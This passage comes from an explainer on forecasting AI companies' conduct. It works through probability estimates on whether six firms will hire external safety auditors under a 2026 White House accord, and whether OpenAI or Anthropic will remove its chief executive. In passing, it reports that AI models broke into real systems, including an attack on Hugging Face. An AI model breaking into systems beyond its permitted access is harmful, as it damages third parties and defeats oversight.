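One surprising outcome is still some evidence. Suppose a forecaster in June thought that 10% and 40% were equally plausible values for the true chance of a pause. If the question resolved yes, 40% is now four times as likely as 10%, so she should give the higher value a probability of 80%. But she should also run this calculation on the conduct questions that resolved as expected, such as whether Anthropic would create a board risk committee (it did not), even though these attract much less attention.

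### Forecasts of what AI can do and what it earns

Forecasts about AI technology have a much longer record than forecasts about AI companies' conduct. The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every year, includes predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous set. Of 69 graded predictions, 57% came true, counting each partial success as half. Among those from 2018 to 2024, the share was 75% for predictions about industry and 38% for predictions about investment.

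Industry is the closest of these categories to company conduct, but its 75% hit rate is limited evidence of forecasting skill. The predictions came without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check whether events that the authors thought 70% likely happened 70% of the time. The hit rate also depends on how bold the authors were. Someone could have scored 100% by predicting every year up to 2025 that no leading company would pause all its large training runs. The sample is also small. With only 69 predictions, the 95% interval around 57% runs from about 45% to 69%, and each category has fewer predictions than that.

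Some forecasts about capability are also partly about conduct. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that some forecasters had overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report their models' scores on cybersecurity tests. The highest published score depends on what the best model can do and on whether its maker publishes the result. A high score advertises the model, which gives the company a reason to publish it. Forecasters who thought a high score would embarrass the company guessed too low, even if they were right about what the model could do.

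Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even Todd, who is more bullish than most forecasters, expected a top score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, but models had reached 94% by September.

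Revenue depends on what customers do, so it is neither a capability nor a decision by the company. The superforecasters' error resembles the one a forecaster would have made by applying large firms' growth rates to Anthropic. It is very weak evidence of whether they would misjudge a board's decision or a promise with a deadline, because those depend on how people in organisations behave, which changes more slowly than AI does.

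Errors in forecasting capabilities can still carry over to forecasts of conduct when a company's decision depends on what its models can do. OpenAI paused partly because a new model might be dangerously good at hacking, and both companies had just seen their models break into real systems. A forecaster who expected such abilities to arrive in 2028 would have given a low chance of an incident in 2026, and therefore of a pause, however well she understood the companies. If she records the probability of an incident separately from the probability that a company would pause in response, she can find out afterwards which was wrong.

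## Two forecasts worked through

Both forecasts below are dated 6 December 2026. One is about whether six companies will all keep a promise by the end of the month. The other is about whether OpenAI or Anthropic will remove its chief executive in the next two years. Many of the inputs are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and redo the arithmetic.

### The accord and its deadlines

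On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" here is simply Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies training frontier models should have:

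- internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from getting into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. It also had no firm deadlines, as The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) points out. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. Stan sets out the commitments that the White House published that evening:

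| What each company committed to | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Aim to convene independent directors to review compliance | End of January 2027 |

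News reports differ on which commitments the companies only "aim" to meet. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House as saying that the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" but only "will aim" to hold the board meeting. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, applies "will aim" to all the commitments. A forecaster who relied on Faisal would think the auditor promise was less firm than it is.

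Most of the detail is still missing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't establish who is qualified to audit an AI company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. For example, a firm could help design a company's controls and then be paid to judge them. Desai runs a business that sells such assessments and would profit from stricter standards, but the complaint seems fair. The accord also sets no deadline for auditors to finish anything. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so a company could plausibly argue that an auditor has no standards to audit against yet.

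### Wording the auditor question

The question "Will all six hire an external safety auditor by 31 December?" specifies the actors and the date but leaves unclear what counts as hiring an external safety auditor. The September text allows an "auditor or evaluator", while the December statement mentions only an auditor. Anthropic was already using an outside firm in July to test its models' hacking abilities. That firm was arguably an evaluator, but it wasn't checking whether Anthropic's controls worked. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, has proposed that AI companies test one another's models, which would make the testers external but hardly independent.

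A usable version is: "On 31 December 2026, will each of the six companies have a signed agreement with an outside organisation to assess the safety controls on its most capable models?" The rules would add that:

- another signatory doesn't count as an outside organisation;
- an agreement older than the accord counts only if it covers the company's controls;
- the judge will accept a statement by the company, or one by the White House that covers the company, published by 31 January 2027;
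- the answer is no if there is no such evidence for any one of the six.

None of the six appears to have announced by 6 December that it had hired an auditor under the accord. That is only weak evidence against compliance, because the deadline was three days old and companies seldom announce a contract before they sign it.

This question is about hiring, not safety. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a duty for companies to fix what the testers find. Forecasting whether the audits will make models safer requires a question about a later outcome, perhaps whether any company delays a release because of an audit.

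### A rate for each company

The obvious reference class is the last set of voluntary commitments to the White House, made in 2023, but very little in it resembles signing a contract by a certain day. Companies averaged 53% in Wang and colleagues' scoring of those commitments. That average combines very different promises, most of them without a deadline, and weights Apple and Salesforce the same as OpenAI.

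A better class is promises that have a deadline, take little effort to keep and are easy to check. The closest case is the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025. All the current signatories except Nvidia made that promise, and four of those five kept it. The Jeffreys estimate from four successes in five is 4.5/6, or 75%.

Several things justify a higher forecast. Hiring an auditor costs these companies almost nothing compared with their revenue, and they don't have to change a model or delay a release to do it. Some of them had also asked for something similar. Rubio-Licht reports that two weeks before the accord, OpenAI was backing a bill that would require outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees. Google was discussing an industry testing body with both companies.

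The companies also have reason to fear the government. In October the task force warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Nobody has specified a penalty, but in June the Commerce Department had already made Anthropic withdraw its two best models within days of releasing them.

However, four weeks including Christmas is a short time to choose a firm, check it for conflicts and agree on what it may see. Company lawyers may slow this down, because an auditor's written findings could become evidence in court. OpenAI already faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

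The administration that set the deadlines has missed some too. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) covers several overdue federal tasks, including an evaluation of state AI laws that the Commerce Department was supposed to publish. Officials used to missed deadlines may not object to an auditor who arrives in January.

Overall, 85% for each company seems reasonable. It is a judgement based on five cases, and someone could defend 75% or 90%.

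### From one company to six

If the six companies decided independently, the chance that all of them comply would be the individual chance raised to the sixth power. An individual chance of 53% gives 0.53⁶, or 2%, and one of 85% gives 38%. If either all six companies or none hired an auditor, the chance that all six comply would equal the chance that one does.

| Chance for each company | All six, if independent | All six, if they move together | At least four, if independent |
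|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 2% | 53% | 40% |
| 80% | 26% | 80% | 90% |
| 85% | 38% | 85% | 95% |
| 95% | 74% | 95% | over 99% |

At 85%, assuming independence changes the answer by 47 percentage points. Before multiplying the probabilities, a forecaster therefore gains more from examining that assumption than from deciding between 80% and 85%.

The companies' decisions are clearly not independent. The companies face the same officials and the same deadline, and Faisal reports that the task force will now communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association. If the forum finds a few acceptable firms and drafts a standard contract, nearly every company will probably sign one. If the companies decide together that they need the January standards first, several will be late.

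One way to allow for this is to split the forecast into two scenarios. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the process goes smoothly, in which case each company has a 97% chance of hiring in time, and a 30% chance that it stalls, in which case each has a 57% chance. The average for one company is still 85%. Within each scenario, the forecaster can treat the companies as independent:

0.7 × 0.97⁶ + 0.3 × 0.57⁶ = 0.583 + 0.010 = 59%

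The same method gives an 84% chance that at least four of the six comply. That is lower than the 95% in the table because dependence between the companies makes it more likely that several fail together. Dependence also raises the chance that all six comply.

The scenarios also show how much to update on news. If one company announces an auditor next week, a smooth process becomes more likely, and the chance for all six rises from 59% to 70%. If the companies were independent, it would rise only from 38% to 44%.

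So far each company has had the same 85% chance, but some are less likely to comply than others. xAI had only a draft ready for the Seoul deadline, and Nvidia mainly sells chips, so it may have fewer safety staff to run the process. If SpaceX has only a 75% chance, then the chance for all six can't be above 75%, however correlated the companies' decisions are. Four out of five companies met the Seoul deadline, so "Will all five do it?" would have resolved no. Allowing for the companies less likely to comply, a 55% chance that all six will hire an auditor in time seems fair.

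### What the judge will be able to see

A company can hire an auditor without disclosing it. The December commitments require the companies to announce a roadmap for their controls but don't clearly require them to name the auditor.

The White House may announce that everyone has complied, which would settle all six cases at once. It did something similar with its framework for reviewing new models, which was due by 1 August. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, an official said the government had finished on schedule, but outsiders could not verify this because the framework was unpublished.

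Suppose that if all six companies hire in time, there is a 70% chance of acceptable public evidence for every one of them by the end of January. Suppose also that if they don't, there is a 10% chance that the White House will declare success anyway, perhaps by counting an evaluator that one company already used. The judge would then say yes with probability

0.55 × 70% + 0.45 × 10% = 43%

That is the forecast for the question as worded: 43%, made on 6 December 2026.

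The rules on evidence matter about as much as the companies do. If the judge ignored the White House and insisted that each company name its auditor, the 70% might fall to 25% and the 10% to zero. The forecast would then be 14%. Two forecasters who agree about what the companies will do could still publish 14% and 43% because they assume different rules on evidence.

### Wording the question about removal

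The other question is whether the governing body of OpenAI or Anthropic will remove the company's chief executive between 6 December 2026 and 31 December 2028. The chief executives are Sam Altman at OpenAI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic. The question covers two companies for slightly more than two years, or about four company-years.

For this forecast, "remove" includes a dismissal that the board later reverses, so Altman's in 2023 would have counted even though he was back within days. It includes a resignation only if the company or one of its directors confirms that the board demanded it, so Jensen Huang's official resignation from Nvidia would not have counted.

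Someone who holds a contract with OpenAI might care more about who is in charge a month later. She should count only removals that last, which gives a lower probability than counting every removal.

### Starting rates

Before looking up any data, a forecaster might guess that ordinary firms remove their chief executive in 3% of company-years. The chance of at least one removal in four company-years is then

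1 − (1 − 0.03)⁴ = 11%

The measured rate is close. exechange classed 3.3% of company-years as ending in a forced departure, which gives 13%. Its rate for 2024 alone, 4.5%, would give 17%.

The companies' own record is much shorter. OpenAI announced itself in December 2015 and Anthropic in May 2021, which gives about 16.5 company-years in total. There has been one removal in that time, so the Jeffreys estimate is 1.5/17.5, or 8.6% a year. If only lasting removals count, there have been none, and the estimate is 0.5/17.5, or 2.9% a year.

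| Starting class | Yearly rate | At least one in four company-years |
|---|---|---|
| Guess for ordinary firms | 3% | 11% |
| 3,000 largest US listed firms, 2017–2025 | 3.3% | 13% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, any removal | 8.6% | 30% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, lasting removals only | 2.9% | 11% |

The last row happens to match the first, but that is no reason to be more confident in the estimate. The record contains no events, so the 11% comes entirely from the half an event that the Jeffreys formula adds.

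Even the number of company-years is debatable. Altman became chief executive only in 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary. If the count for OpenAI starts then, the two companies have about 13 company-years, and the 30% becomes 36%. The record was also partly selected for containing a removal, since people ask this question about OpenAI largely because its board once dismissed Altman.

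Wasserman's rate of 21% a year would give a forecast of 61%, but it doesn't belong in the table because it is for founders of young start-ups, and Altman and Amodei run two of the most valuable companies in the world.

### Pooling the rates

The question's wording counts any removal, so the estimates to combine are 13% from ordinary firms and 30% from the two companies. Their plain average is 21%, or 20% if the forecaster averages the log-odds. The 30% shouldn't be averaged with the lower 11%, because they are answers to different questions.

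Equal weights are too generous to a record that contains one event. Partial pooling gives that record less influence. If the true rate varies between kinds of firm with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, the broad class is worth

0.033 × 0.967 / 0.025² − 1 = 50 company-years

At a rate of 3.3%, those 50 imaginary company-years contain 1.65 removals. Adding the real record gives

(1.65 + 1) / (50 + 16.5) = 4.0% a year

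and so a 15% chance in four company-years. If kinds of firm differ more than this, the companies' own record deserves more weight. A standard deviation of 3.9 points makes the broad class worth 20 company-years and raises the answer to 17%.

### Adjusting for boards and share offerings

The pooled rate treats OpenAI and Anthropic alike, but it is now easier to imagine a removal at OpenAI.

California's attorney general is investigating the attack on Hugging Face. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into other systems. Findings against Altman personally would give the directors the documented case that their predecessors lacked in 2023. This might justify raising OpenAI's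 rate by half.

Other facts lower the estimate. The present directors know how the last attempt ended, and the Foundation's board overlaps so much with the company's that no separate group could easily overrule them. OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Basu reports that in September it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. A board that dismisses its chief executive during either sale may have to postpone it. Reducing OpenAI's rate by a sixth to account for these facts brings it to 5% a year, which is 25% above the pooled rate.

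Anthropic has already listed, but the listing alone is no reason to raise its rate, because the base rate includes ordinary pressure from shareholders. The founders' control is less typical. They dominate the general vote, which chooses three directors. If those three supported Amodei, removing him would take the votes of all four of the trust's directors, and one of the trust's seats was still empty in early October.

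Anthropic could face government pressure that ordinary firms mostly don't. The administration has quarrelled with the company all year, and it had a say in Huang's return to Nvidia. But when Trump demanded in August 2025 that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign, Tan met with him and kept the job. Halving the pooled rate for Anthropic, to 2% a year, makes a small allowance for this pressure.

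Each company contributes about two years:

1 − 0.95² × 0.98² = 13%

The forecast on 6 December 2026 is therefore 13%, with roughly a 10% chance of a removal at OpenAI and 4% at Anthropic. If neither company has removed its chief executive by the end of 2027 and nothing else has changed, the forecast for the remaining year should fall to about 7%.

### Which judgement matters most

The final figure is the same as the starting figure, which was based on ordinary firms. The steps in between were still useful because they could have changed it. In the table, only one judgement changes at a time.

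| Change | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Count only removals that last | 8% |
| Use ordinary firms alone | 11% |
| Skip the adjustments for boards, scrutiny and share offerings | 15% |
| Treat ordinary firms as worth 5 company-years, not 50 | 18% |
| Use the two companies' record alone | 27% |

Leaving out ordinary firms changes the forecast most, because of one weekend in November 2023. If that weekend isn't counted, the unpooled estimate falls from 30% to 11%. The adjustments for each company's board and share sale took the most research but change the forecast by only two percentage points.

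Two forecasters who disagree here should therefore start with Altman's removal. One may see it as proof that a mission-minded board will act when it loses confidence in a chief executive, while the other may think it deterred later boards from trying. Data on ordinary firms can't settle which reading is right.

### A checklist of errors

| Error | How to notice it |
|---|---|
| The rate and the question count different events | A well-known past case is a yes under one and a no under the other, as Altman's removal is when only lasting removals count |
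| The class mixes unlike promises | The average includes cases that nobody would choose individually, such as Apple's score on the 2023 commitments |
| The forecast multiplies chances that depend on each other | One piece of news, such as a standard contract for auditors, would change every one of them |
| The forecast is about the event but the judge sees only the evidence | It is easy to describe a world in which the company did it and the answer is still no |
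| A single case carries the estimate | Deleting it cuts the forecast by more than half, from 30% to 11% |
| An adjustment repeats what the base rate already includes | The reason for it, such as pressure from shareholders, applies to most members of the class |
| The rate and the question cover different periods | A two-year forecast for two companies comes out equal to the yearly rate for one |
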